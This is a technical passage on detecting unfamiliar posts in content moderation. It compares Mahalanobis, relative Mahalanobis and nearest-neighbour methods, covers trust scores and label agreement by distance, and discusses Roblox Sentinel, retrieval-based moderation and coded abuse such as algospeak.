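A covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate numbers to estimate. With 500 labelled posts in two classes, the posts vary around their class centres in at most 498 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 270 others, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the Mahalanobis formula cannot be applied.

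Having more examples than dimensions fixes this, but some directions still look narrower in the sample than they really are, and inverting the covariance matrix exaggerates the error. If a direction has a true variance of 0.25 but an estimated variance of 0.01, a familiar post 0.5 units from the centre along that direction scores $0.25/0.01 = 25$ instead of $0.25/0.25 = 1$.

*Regularisation* reduces the problem by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance in every direction, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \varepsilon I$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the same post scores $0.25/0.11 = 2.3$. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the directions count more equally, and the ranking approaches that of ordinary distance to the nearest centre. Another solution is to keep only the directions with the most variance, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did in some tests. Both methods reduce or remove the influence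 of low-variance directions, so they can also miss a new kind of post that differs only in those directions.

A team can check whether it has enough examples by comparing the average squared distance to the class centres for training posts and for new posts of the same kind. Without regularisation, the average for training posts, each measured to its own class centre, is exactly the number of dimensions, here 768. The average for new posts is higher because the matrix was not fitted to them. If the data are Gaussian, it is about 1,250 with 2,000 training examples and about 800 with 20,000. If the gap is large, the team needs more regularisation or fewer dimensions, and a threshold based on the training posts would be far too low.

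### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A post can be far from every class centre for reasons that have nothing to do with its class, such as its length or layout. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, try to remove this part of the distance. They fit one more Gaussian, with centre $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training data without regard to labels. They then subtract the squared distance to this background Gaussian:

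$$R(z) = M(z) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0).$$

A high score means that the class model explains the post badly compared with the background model.

Suppose the harmless and abusive classes are equally large, with centres at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Their shared covariance has variances of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, as before. The background Gaussian is centred at $(2,0)$. Its vertical variance is also 0.25, but its horizontal variance is 8 because the gap between the class centres adds 4.

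| Post | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | $4/4 = 1$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| $(0,2)$ | $4/0.25 = 16$ | $4/8 + 4/0.25 = 16.5$ | $-0.5$ |
| $(14,0)$ | $100/4 = 25$ | $144/8 = 18$ | $7$ |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the post at $(0,2)$ well above the one at $(2,0)$, but the relative version ranks it below. The unusual vertical position of the post at $(0,2)$ adds 16 to both distances, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The post's relative score of $-0.5$ is the same as that of a post at the harmless centre, and it would stay the same if the post were at $(0,200)$.

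Whether the relative version helps depends on what the vertical direction represents. If it is mostly length, the relative version correctly does not flag a long but otherwise ordinary post. But if new slang moves posts upward, the relative version will miss posts containing "frimble" or "zindle" that plain Mahalanobis distance would have flagged.

The cancellation is not special to this example. With $N_c$ of the $N$ training examples in class $c$, the background covariance always equals

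$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N} (\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top.$$

The added part depends only on the class centres. Once the embedding is rescaled so that $\Sigma$ is equal in all directions, the added part widens the background in at most $K-1$ directions for $K$ classes, and the other directions cancel. This leaves up to 149 directions for a classifier with 150 kinds of request, but only one for a yes-or-no abuse classifier, which is the direction that best separates abusive from harmless posts under the Gaussian model.

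The relative score also mixes unfamiliarity with doubt about the label. The posts at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ are equally far from the harmless centre, but their relative scores are 1 and $-1$ because $(2,0)$ lies halfway between the two classes. The post at $(2,0)$ may be contested, with plenty of similar examples in both classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance is therefore a poor detector of new language for a classifier with only two labels.

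### Which directions reveal unfamiliar inputs

Ren and colleagues motivated the subtraction with an image test, using CIFAR-100 as the ID data and the similar CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variance and hardly at all in the rest. Plain Mahalanobis distance sums over all directions, so the uninformative ones masked the useful ones. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

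They also tested both versions on text, where the task was to distinguish 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant from requests of other kinds. With BERT before fine-tuning, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning, both versions scored 0.98, probably because fine-tuning had already removed most of the directions that don't separate the classes. The relative version is therefore most useful with a general encoder and many labels.

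Kamoi and Kobayashi found almost the reverse in an easier task, where the ID data were CIFAR-10 pictures and the OOD data were photographs of house numbers. Using only the nine directions with the most variance, they could classify the pictures with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% using only the other 503. But those 503 directions were better at detecting the house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.88 for the top nine. A single Gaussian fitted without labels did as well as the full class-based detector.

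The difference between the tasks may explain the two results. House numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-10 pictures, so they can stand out in directions that have little to do with the classes, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share the same general style. The useful directions also depend on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated this kind of analysis on several image models and found that some needed only a few high-variance directions, while one did best using mainly the low-variance ones.

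New abuse on a single platform is closer to the CIFAR-100 test, but there is no particular reason to expect a coined word to move a post along the directions that separate the existing labels. These experiments don't show which directions matter for abuse, so a team with several labels should compute both versions and compare them on held-out examples of abuse.

### The length of the embedding

Mahalanobis detectors also have a problem with embedding length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes two image models, one of which classified ImageNet slightly better than the other (87.1% against 84.5%) but had a much higher miss rate on the same OOD images (58.2% against 31.3%). The first model's embedding lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Images with long embeddings got high scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether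 or not they were familiar.

*Mahalanobis++* divides every embedding by its length before computing the centres and the covariance, and does the same to each new input. This cut the first model's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 models and five OOD datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, while the relative version improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The method is easy to adopt because it adds no settings to tune, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out.

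Dividing embeddings by their length also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the rejected ones came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before the division and 728 after it. A similar effect would matter in moderation if some communities' posts had unusually long embeddings, because without the division those posts would receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

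The division made the detector worse for three of the 44 models. In two of them the lengths were already about as regular as the Gaussian model predicts, so there was nothing to fix. Janiak and colleagues tried a compromise that divides each embedding by its length raised to a power $\beta$:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the embedding unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales it to length 1. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ scales embeddings of lengths 4 and 16 to lengths 2 and 4, which reduces the difference in length but doesn't remove it.

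They choose $\beta$ using only familiar data. For each candidate value, they estimate how many directions the examples spread into locally and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. They multiply the two and look for a turning point in the product as $\beta$ changes. Averaged over 12 image models, this gave a miss rate of 35.3%, against 36.0% with $\beta = 1$ and 37.2% with $\beta = 0$. The gain over simple normalisation is small for the extra work.

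These results may not carry over to text. Many text encoders already return embeddings of length 1, so *Mahalanobis++* changes nothing for them. For embeddings from a classifier's own hidden layer, a team can plot the lengths of familiar posts' embeddings against their Mahalanobis distances. If the two rise together, normalising is worth trying.

### Which method does better

Published comparisons disagree on which method works better. Sun and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet, and found a miss rate of 54.7% for nearest-neighbour distance and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but found miss rates of 67.8% for nearest-neighbour distance and 49.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The two groups used differently trained versions of the network and different out-of-distribution images.

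Results also vary within a single study. Sun and colleagues report that, with a CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of house numbers and nearest neighbours missed 28%, but on photographs of places Mahalanobis distance missed 84% and nearest neighbours 48%. Training the network to pull images of the same class together cut the average nearest-neighbour miss rate from 29% to 11%. Switching from Mahalanobis distance to nearest neighbours on the original network lowered the average only from 38% to 29%.

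For text, the choice of embedding also seems to matter at least as much as the formula. In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 19 methods on eight datasets of news, reviews, emotions and spam. They trained each detector on one set of normal texts, then tested how well it found texts from another class. They tested neither plain nearest-neighbour distance nor Mahalanobis distance, but two of their detectors use neighbours. The *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares the density of examples around a text with the density around its neighbours. LUNAR trains a small neural network on the distances to a text's neighbours.

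LUNAR with OpenAI's largest embedding model had the highest AUROC on five of the eight datasets. On the emotion dataset, LUNAR scored 0.93 with this model but 0.52 with BERT. On text-message spam, the best score with any embedding was 0.79, while DATE, a method trained to detect individual words that don't fit their context, scored 0.94. Spam messages often contain telltale strings such as phone numbers and prize codes, which an embedding of the whole message may obscure.

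A coined insult in an otherwise ordinary sentence could be lost in the same way. Li and colleagues had no abuse dataset, so this is only a plausible guess, but it is a reason to check for unfamiliar words separately. Counting the words that never occur in the training data would catch "frimble" but not "lanterns".

### Clusters, rare classes and cost

For abuse data, the methods differ most clearly in how they treat a class with several clusters. "Abusive" may cover insults, threats and sexual harassment, which have little in common. If insults cluster at 0 and threats at 10 along one direction, and the two groups are equally large, the centre of the class is at 5, where there are no examples. A new post at 5 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, which rates it as familiar as a post can be, even though its nearest neighbour is about 5 units away.

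A team can reduce this problem by giving each category its own centre, even if the classifier has only one output for abuse. If there are no category labels, the team can run a clustering algorithm on each class and use the cluster centres. Using several centres is at least as important for harmless posts, since they cover every topic on the site.

Nearest-neighbour distance is hard to interpret when some clusters are denser than others. A distance of 0.3 is unusual near a cluster of copied jokes that lie 0.05 apart, but normal among long personal stories that lie 0.3 apart. Local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. But in a CIFAR-10 test by Sun and colleagues, LOF had a miss rate of 40%, compared with 11% for plain nearest-neighbour distance on the same embeddings.

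Rare classes cause problems whether the covariance is shared or estimated separately for each class. The shared covariance weights each class by its number of examples, so it mostly describes the common ones. Suppose 95% of the examples are harmless, with a variance of 1 in some direction, and 5% are abusive, with a variance of 9. The shared variance is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 9 = 1.4$. An ordinary abusive post 3 units from the abusive centre, one standard deviation for its class, should have a squared distance of 1 in that direction, but the shared variance gives $9/1.4 = 6.4$. The detector would then flag familiar abuse as unfamiliar. Giving the rare class its own covariance would fix this bias, but estimating it would take far more examples than a rare class usually has.

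The table compares the costs for 100,000 examples, 768 dimensions and two classes.

| | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A familiar post has at least $k$ examples close by | Each class is one Gaussian cloud, and all clouds have the same shape | As for Mahalanobis, and unfamiliar posts stand out in the directions that separate the classes |
| Memory | 307 MB | 2.4 MB | 4.7 MB |
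| Multiplications per post | 77 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Several clusters in one class | Handles them | Can treat the gap between them as familiar | Same problem |
| Rare class | Looks unfamiliar if it has fewer than $k$ examples | Uses a spread estimated mostly from common classes | Same problem |
| Main setting to choose | $k$ | Amount of regularisation | Amount of regularisation |

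For most moderation teams, nearest-neighbour distance is the better method to start with. Abuse datasets usually have several clusters per class, and they are small enough that the search adds little computation. The search also returns the closest labelled posts, so a moderator can read them and see how people labelled them. Mahalanobis distance is worth adding when the team has detailed categories and many examples per dimension, or when it can't keep users' posts or their embeddings for long and has to store only summaries.

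## How far a neighbour's label can be trusted

A moderator who opens an alarm may be inclined to give the new post the same label as its closest example, such as a threat labelled abusive. This is more reasonable when the example is close and when labels change slowly across the embedding.

### What a nearby label implies

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a moderator would label post $x$ abusive. Suppose that this probability never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, so that for any two posts

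$$|\eta(x)-\eta(x')| \le L\, d(x,x').$$

This is a *smoothness assumption*. If $x'$ is a labelled neighbour of the new post $x$, then $\eta(x)$ is at least $\eta(x') - L\,d(x,x')$.

If $L = 1.5$ and a neighbour has a 0.95 probability of being abusive, a new post at distance 0.2 has a probability of at least $0.95 - 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.65$, so it is more likely abusive than not. At distance 0.3 the lower bound is 0.50. At distance 0.6 it is 0.05, so the post may well be abusive, but the neighbour gives almost no reason to think so. Beyond about 0.63, the bound doesn't rule out any probability.

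The calculation assumes that the team knows the neighbour's probability, but it usually has only a label. A post that one annotator marked as abusive could have a probability of 0.95 or 0.55. Labels from several neighbours narrow the range. Suppose that ten examples lie within 0.2 of the new post, and that ten annotators independently labelled them all abusive. If the average probability of the ten were below 0.74, ten abusive labels in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The average is therefore probably at least 0.74, and the new post's probability at least $0.74 - 0.30 = 0.44$. Ten unanimous neighbours at this distance are therefore not enough to conclude that the post is more likely abusive than not. Twenty would be barely enough, because they would raise the lower bound to 0.56.

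### Why nobody knows L for a new kind of abuse

To estimate $L$, a team needs pairs of labelled posts that are close together but have different probabilities, and these are easy to find. "I'll kill you tonight" and "I'll kill you at chess tonight" share most of their words, and an embedding might place them 0.05 apart. If their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, $L$ is at least $0.90/0.05 = 18$. With $L = 18$, a neighbour with a probability of 0.95 puts no limit on the probability of any post more than 0.053 away.

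A single value of $L$ that holds across a whole site is therefore too large to be useful. A smaller value may hold in some regions, for example among crude insults, where changing a word or two rarely changes the label. But a team has to label posts in a region to find out whether a smaller value holds there, and a new kind of abuse falls where there are no labels. For example, a value of $L$ measured among football insults does not transfer to threats about fake videos.

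In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), Cover and Hart studied a classifier that copies the label of the closest example. They proved that with two classes and an unlimited supply of examples, its error rate is at most $2R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, copying the nearest label is wrong at most 18% of the time.

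The proof works because the nearest example gets closer to the new post as examples accumulate, until the two have practically the same probability $\eta$ of being labelled abusive. If their labels are independent, they differ with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. For $\eta = 0.95$ this is 9.5%, so a neighbour's label can be wrong for the new post about one time in ten even when the two posts are almost identical.

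*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) works out how quickly the error falls with a finite number of examples. It measures smoothness by how much of the data lies between two points, rather than by the distance between them. Both results apply only to new posts from the same source as the examples, so they don't cover a post from a region where that source rarely or never produced any.

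### The trust score

Neighbours' labels can also serve as a check on the classifier. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the classifier's answer with the nearest examples of each class:

1. Within each class, measure every example's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour of the same class, and drop a chosen share of the examples, starting with the most isolated.
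2. Measure the distance from the new post to the closest remaining example of the class that the classifier predicted, and to the closest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class. The result is the *trust score*.

Suppose the classifier labels a post harmless, but the nearest abusive example is at distance 0.1 and the nearest harmless one is at 0.2. The trust score is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. A score below 1 means the post is closer to another class than to the predicted one, which is a reason to doubt the prediction.

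Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score with three types of classifier on five benchmark datasets with relatively few dimensions. The score separated right answers from wrong ones more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did, but its advantage shrank as they trained the classifier to higher accuracy. On three image collections it gave little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the image results are probably the better guide to what a moderation team can expect.

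They also prove that, with enough examples, a sufficiently high score means the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low score means it disagrees. Since even the best possible classifier is often wrong about contested posts, a high score does not guarantee a correct label. The proof also assumes that whenever a post is clearly closer to one class than to the others, it is more likely to belong to that class. This is hard to accept for new abuse, because whether closeness predicts the class is what a moderator looking at an unfamiliar post is trying to find out.

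Like the difference between the distances to two reference sets, this ratio hides how far away the examples are. Take two posts that the classifier calls abusive:

| | Nearest abusive example | Nearest harmless example | Trust score | Lower bound on the probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar post | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar post | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.05 |

The last column uses $L = 1.5$ and a nearest abusive example with a probability of 0.95, as before. The two posts have equal trust scores, but the abusive neighbour is strong evidence about the familiar post and very weak evidence about the unfamiliar one. The team therefore still needs the smaller of the two distances.

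Dropping isolated examples is also risky for abuse data. Suppose the training set has 1,000 abusive posts, including 30 blackmail posts that lie far from one another. Dropping the most isolated 5% removes 50 posts, which could include all 30 blackmail posts. Jiang and colleagues skipped this step on the larger image collections and still got reasonable results, so a team with rare categories can skip it.

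Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, replace the fixed ratio with a small trained network called NeighborAgg. Its inputs are the classifier's probabilities and the new item's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class. Similarity is $e^{-d}$, which preserves absolute distance. In the table, the familiar post has similarities of 0.90 and 0.82 to the two classes, and the unfamiliar post has 0.55 and 0.30. On tabular datasets, they report average gains of 2% in AUC and 7.63% in a measure of precision. On one of them, the Adult census dataset, methods that used the classifier's output beat those that used neighbours alone, which is a reason to keep both.

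However, NeighborAgg does not solve the problem of unfamiliar posts. It learns how much weight to give neighbours' labels from held-out items of the same kind as the training data. Few of those items are far from every training example, so its output for a distant post is an extrapolation, like the classifier's.

### When every neighbour agrees

The earlier calculation, in which ten abusive labels gave an average probability of at least 0.74, holds only if the ten neighbours are separate posts that were judged independently. Otherwise, moderators may find ten matching labels more reassuring than they should.

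Copies break the first condition. If eight of the ten neighbours are copies of one message, the vote includes only three different posts. If all three are labelled abusive, we can conclude only that the average probability is at least about 0.37, and at distance 0.2 the lower bound for the new post drops to 0.07. Removing near-duplicates from the reference set prevents most of this, though rewritten versions of one joke can remain.

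A unanimous vote for "harmless" may also reflect how common harmless posts are. If 97% of the reference set is harmless, ten examples picked at random are all harmless 74% of the time. The neighbours of a very distant post are selected by distance, but they may be little more relevant to it than random examples. Ten abusive neighbours are far less likely to turn up by chance. A vote is easier to interpret alongside each label's share of the reference set. A unanimous harmless vote from distant neighbours should not cancel an alarm.

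Annotators can also share a mistake. Suppose the instructions list a word as an insult, although one community uses it as a friendly greeting. Annotators from outside that community label all 40 posts with the word abusive. A new greeting then has ten abusive neighbours at a tiny distance, and the vote is unanimous and wrong. Neither a larger $k$ nor a stricter distance limit helps, because the error is in the labels. (If a word's meaning has changed since annotators labelled the examples, the labels may have been right at the time and still mislead.)

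Xiong and colleagues extend their method to search for mislabelled examples. They treat an example as suspicious when the classifier's prediction differs from its label but matches its neighbours' labels. This can find an isolated slip, such as one friendly greeting labelled abusive among 39 labelled harmless, but not a mistake that all the neighbours share, because the classifier has learned it too. To find shared mistakes, the team needs people who know the community to relabel a sample.

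### Measuring label agreement by distance

Since $L$ is unknown, a team has to measure *label agreement* on its own posts, separately for each range of distances. Label agreement is the share of posts whose true label matches that of their nearest labelled example.

The test posts should be newer than every example in the reference set, because the team wants to know how well old labels predict new posts. For each post, the team finds the nearest example and notes its distance and label. It then divides the posts into distance bands and draws the same number from each, because a plain random sample would leave the distant bands nearly empty. Moderators label the sampled posts without seeing the neighbours, whose labels could influence their own.

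If $p$ is the measured agreement and $n$ the number of posts in the band, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% agreement, a sample of 200 posts gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A sample of 20 gives a margin of about 17.5 points, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to 97.5%. The formula for the margin fails when nearly all the labels match. If 20 out of 20 match, it gives a margin of zero, but a true agreement rate of 86% would still produce 20 matches about one time in 20.

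Overall agreement can be high even when the neighbours' labels don't help predict a post's label. If 97% of new posts and 97% of nearest examples are harmless, labels paired at random agree $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 94\%$ of the time. The team therefore has to report agreement separately for posts with an abusive neighbour and posts with a harmless one. The following invented results are for posts whose nearest example is abusive, on a site where 3% of posts in every band are abusive.

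| Distance to nearest example | Posts labelled | Share that are abusive | 95% interval | How to use the neighbour's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 96% | 93% to 99% | Evidence |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 80% | 74% to 86% | Hint |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 35% | 28% to 42% | Hint |
| Over 0.6 | 20 | 5% | 0% to 25% | Not at all |

The interval in the last row comes from an exact method because the approximate formula is unreliable when only one of 20 posts is abusive.

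Posts with harmless neighbours should get more of the labelling budget than posts with harmful ones, because they need a larger sample. In this example, 97% of all posts are harmless, so a harmless neighbour is informative only if more than 97% of the posts that have one are harmless. At 97%, a sample of 200 posts gives a margin of error of 2.4 points, which is too wide to show whether a harmless neighbour is informative. A sample of 1,000 reduces the margin to about 1.1 points.

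The results also depend on who labels the test posts. If the annotators who mislabelled the friendly greetings also label the test posts, their labels for greetings will agree perfectly with the wrong labels in the reference set. A campaign can also distort the results for a distance band, because 200 versions of one message provide much less evidence than 200 separate messages. The team should keep one version of each message and include annotators who did not work on the reference set.

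### Evidence, hint or neither

A platform can use these measurements to set a rule for each combination of distance band and neighbour label. The 90% and the minimum counts below are judgment calls that each platform should adjust according to how harmful its errors are.

A neighbour's abusive label counts as *evidence* if the lower end of the interval is at least the precision the platform requires of automatic decisions (here 90%) and at least five different examples in the same band have that label. In the table, only posts within 0.2 of an abusive example qualify. The system can then use the label together with the classifier's probability, and take no automatic action when the two conflict.

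The label is a *hint* if the interval is clearly above the share of abusive posts in the whole band but too low for an automatic decision. Only 35% of posts between 0.4 and 0.6 from an abusive example are abusive, which is still more than ten times the site's average. Such a post is therefore probably harmless, and a reviewer who saw only the label would be misled. The reviewer should also see the neighbour's text, its distance and the 35% figure.

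The label should have no influence when the interval includes the average for the band, when the team has labelled fewer than about 50 posts in that band, or when the new post is farther away than any post in the test. In these cases, the reviewer should see the distance but not the neighbour's label.

The team can apply the same rule to harmless labels, but with a stricter requirement based on how much missed abuse it will accept. It should never close an alarm without review on the basis of a harmless neighbour beyond the "evidence" band. A post far enough from the labelled examples to set off an alarm will rarely have a neighbour whose label counts as evidence.

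### Classifiers that read their neighbours

Several moderation systems give neighbours' labels directly to a classifier. An early example is LaGoNN, which Bates and Gurevych describe in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023). It finds the training example closest to a new post and adds information from that example, such as its label and text, to the post before the classifier processes it. The classifier is a small sentence encoder trained on few examples, and LaGoNN adds no parameters to it. Bates and Gurevych report that LaGoNN improved content moderation.

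LaGoNN adds the text and label of the closest training example to a new post, so that the post resembles something the classifier has trained on. This can help with a familiar post but is risky with an unfamiliar one. For the threat about a fake video, the closest example might be "Send me the video by Friday", labelled harmless. Adding that text and label would make the threat look more like an ordinary office message. A team could reduce the risk by adding a neighbour only when its label would count as evidence about the new post.

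*Class-RAG* (2024) applies the idea to a larger language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It keeps one library of safe examples and another of unsafe examples, and every example has a label and a written explanation. For each new prompt, it retrieves the nearest examples from both libraries and passes them to the model, so the more common class can't supply all the examples. But the search returns the nearest examples even when none is close, so the safe and unsafe examples retrieved for an unfamiliar prompt may all be irrelevant.

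Question-answering systems that retrieve documents have a similar problem. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues note that a question outside the system's knowledge base can retrieve weakly related documents, which a language model then turns into a fluent but unjustified answer. They propose a gate that checks whether the question fits the knowledge base. In moderation, such a gate would compare the distance to the nearest labelled examples with the distance bands the team has tested, and withhold the examples if they were too far away.

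The best recent evidence suggests that retrieval helps moderation only modestly. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) tested two ordinary retrieval pipelines, one with commercial models and one with open-source models, and both found only 44% of the unsafe content. Adding rewritten training examples, a more varied selection of neighbours and a decision rule that favours catching harm raised the share to about 56% in both pipelines.

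Overall accuracy stayed at about 66%, so the additional catches must have come with a similar number of new false alarms. The test set was small, and a classifier without retrieval behaved similarly, so the gain may have come more from the added training examples and the decision rule than from the neighbours. Salinas-Medina and Liu split the original posts into training and test sets first, and kept every paraphrase in the same set as its original. This is worth copying, because otherwise a test post's nearest neighbour could be a reworded copy of itself.

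### Roblox Sentinel

Roblox uses labelled neighbours on a much larger scale. Its Sentinel system looks for early signs of *grooming*, in which an adult builds a child's trust to exploit the child. Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and a single message rarely shows what is going on. Roblox describes the method in its 2025 announcement of the release of Sentinel's code.

Sentinel compares each message with two indexes of embeddings. The harmless index contains chat from users with a long, clean record on the platform, which teaches the system Roblox slang. The harmful index contains passages from conversations in which moderators found clear violations of the child-endangerment policy. At the time of the announcement, it held 13,000 examples.

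A message gets a higher risk score the closer it is to the harmful index relative to the harmless one. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* describes the score as a ratio of the two similarities. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the harmless index, while "Where are you from?" matches the harmful one. The second message alone would not send a user to human review, but a continuing pattern would.

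A plain ratio would have the same weakness as the trust score. Sentinel avoids this by filtering out messages that don't meaningfully resemble the examples in either index, so weak resemblances to the harmful examples cannot add up to a flag.

Roblox combines the remaining scores by measuring their *skewness*, which is high when most of a user's messages score low and a few score much higher. If every message scored either 0 or 1, a user with one high score in ten messages would have a skewness of 2.7, and so would a user with ten in a hundred, so sending more messages doesn't by itself make a user look riskier. But a user with five high scores in ten would have a skewness of 0. Skewness therefore helps find people who hide harmful messages among friendly ones, but another measure is needed to find people who send harmful messages openly.

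Roblox's own figures suggest that Sentinel is useful. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped the company submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Roblox also credits Sentinel's proactive approach with 35% of the cases it detected in that period. For the 12 months to 7 August 2026, Roblox puts the share at nearly 70%, according to Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models*.

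These percentages show how Roblox found the cases it knows about, but they don't measure how many it missed. The share could have risen because Sentinel got better, because other channels found fewer cases, or both. Sentinel favours catching harm over avoiding false alarms, as InfoQ reports, and relies on trained analysts to examine what it flags. The number of reports therefore depends on the analysts' work as well as the quality of the scores.

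Roblox announced a second version of Sentinel on 19 August 2026, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de inteligencia artificial detecta señales de acoso sexual en Roblox* (2026). It offers six ways of combining the scores instead of two. Open Source For You reports that in one test the best of 324 configurations reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.894 for the default settings. Here the AUROC measures how well Sentinel ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, not how well it recognises unfamiliar language. The best of 324 results is also likely to be partly luck, so a team should test the winning configuration on conversations that were not used to choose it.

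ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a group that shares open-source safety software, says other platforms can build the indexes from their own examples and use the new version's test tools on their own labelled data. Reviewers can also see what caused the system to flag a case. A platform could use the same data to measure how often messages at each distance share a label before it decides how similar a message must be to count as a match.

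### What the filter could lose

The filter makes sense for Sentinel's task because a platform with billions of messages cannot investigate every odd remark, and an unfamiliar message is weak evidence that its sender is grooming a child. An unfamiliarity detector could use the same information to recognise extrapolation, but it should report the messages that Sentinel filters out.

Roblox argues that the comparison helps Sentinel recognise evolving threats even when they don't exactly match a stored example. This is plausible when a known approach is worded differently. "Which town do you live in?" should be close to "Where are you from?", and a groomer who adopts one new code word may still send other messages that match the harmful index. Because Sentinel assesses a user's messages over time, it can miss some harmful ones and still detect the user.

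The filter is more likely to cause a harm to be missed when all the messages involved are unfamiliar. A group might develop a code for every step of its approach, or write in a language that neither index covers. The harm itself could also be new. The harmful index contains child-endangerment cases, so threats to publish a fake video of a classmate may resemble nothing in it. If such messages don't resemble anything in the harmless index either, the filter removes them, and an analyst may never notice a user who sends twenty of them. New harms expressed in ordinary words are a different problem, because they match the harmless index and get a low score even without the filter.

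A platform can keep the filter for its risk score and still review some of the messages the filter removes. It could not review them all, because even if only 0.1% of Roblox's messages were far from both indexes, that would be about 6 million a day. A small random sample would show what kinds of language the indexes lack. The platform could also group similar filtered messages and first review groups that come from many different users, or that one adult sends to many children. Reviewers could then add new examples to either index.

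## Coded abuse that looks like ordinary language

A post can be a small distance from labelled examples in the embedding even when the classifier has not captured its meaning. This matters most for coded abuse, whose writers choose words that already have a common, harmless use.

### Close neighbours that are wrong

The invented post "Too many lanterns on this street. Somebody should put them out" calls for violence against a group of people, whom the writer calls "lanterns". Suppose the reference set contains ordinary complaints about street lighting, and the post's ten nearest examples are all such complaints, labelled "harmless" and between 0.1 and 0.2 away. The post shares their grammar, their vocabulary and apparently their topic, so a distance check doesn't flag it, and the classifier probably labels it harmless too.

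All ten labels are correct for their own posts. The error comes from applying them to a post that uses the same words to mean something else.

Measuring label agreement would probably not expose coded abuse. Suppose a team samples 1,000 new posts that lie within 0.2 of a harmless example, and two of them are coded abuse. If the annotators recognise both, their labels agree with the harmless label on 99.8% of the posts. If they don't know the code, they label both posts harmless and agreement rises to 100%. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes how some French online communities use "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini interpreted a remark about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison, and the paper notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake.

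A better embedding helps only if the text of the coded post differs in some way from that of harmless posts. If another user complains about real street lamps in exactly the same words, every encoder gives the two posts the same embedding, so their distances from labelled examples, their neighbours and the classifier's probability are also the same. A system that uses only the text can at best estimate how often people use the sentence in each sense.

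A newly coined insult such as "frimble" is easier to find than "lanterns", which is a known word with no telltale parts. The coinage may raise the post's distance, and a check for unknown words would catch it anyway. Some coinages also contain recognisable parts. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the in-group vocabulary of two extremist forums. On a misogynist forum whose users build many words from the same few parts, the best model reached an F1 of 80%. Without the words containing any of seven of those parts, its F1 was 71%.

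### How much disguise a message can carry

Disguising a message from a classifier can also hide it from its readers. Fillies and colleagues examined this trade-off in May 2026 for *algospeak*, language that people alter so that automated moderation misses it but a broad audience still understands it. They call the amount of alteration *modulation*, $d$, and the share of readers who can recover the original meaning *understandability*, $U(d)$. They model understandability as a falling S-shaped curve,

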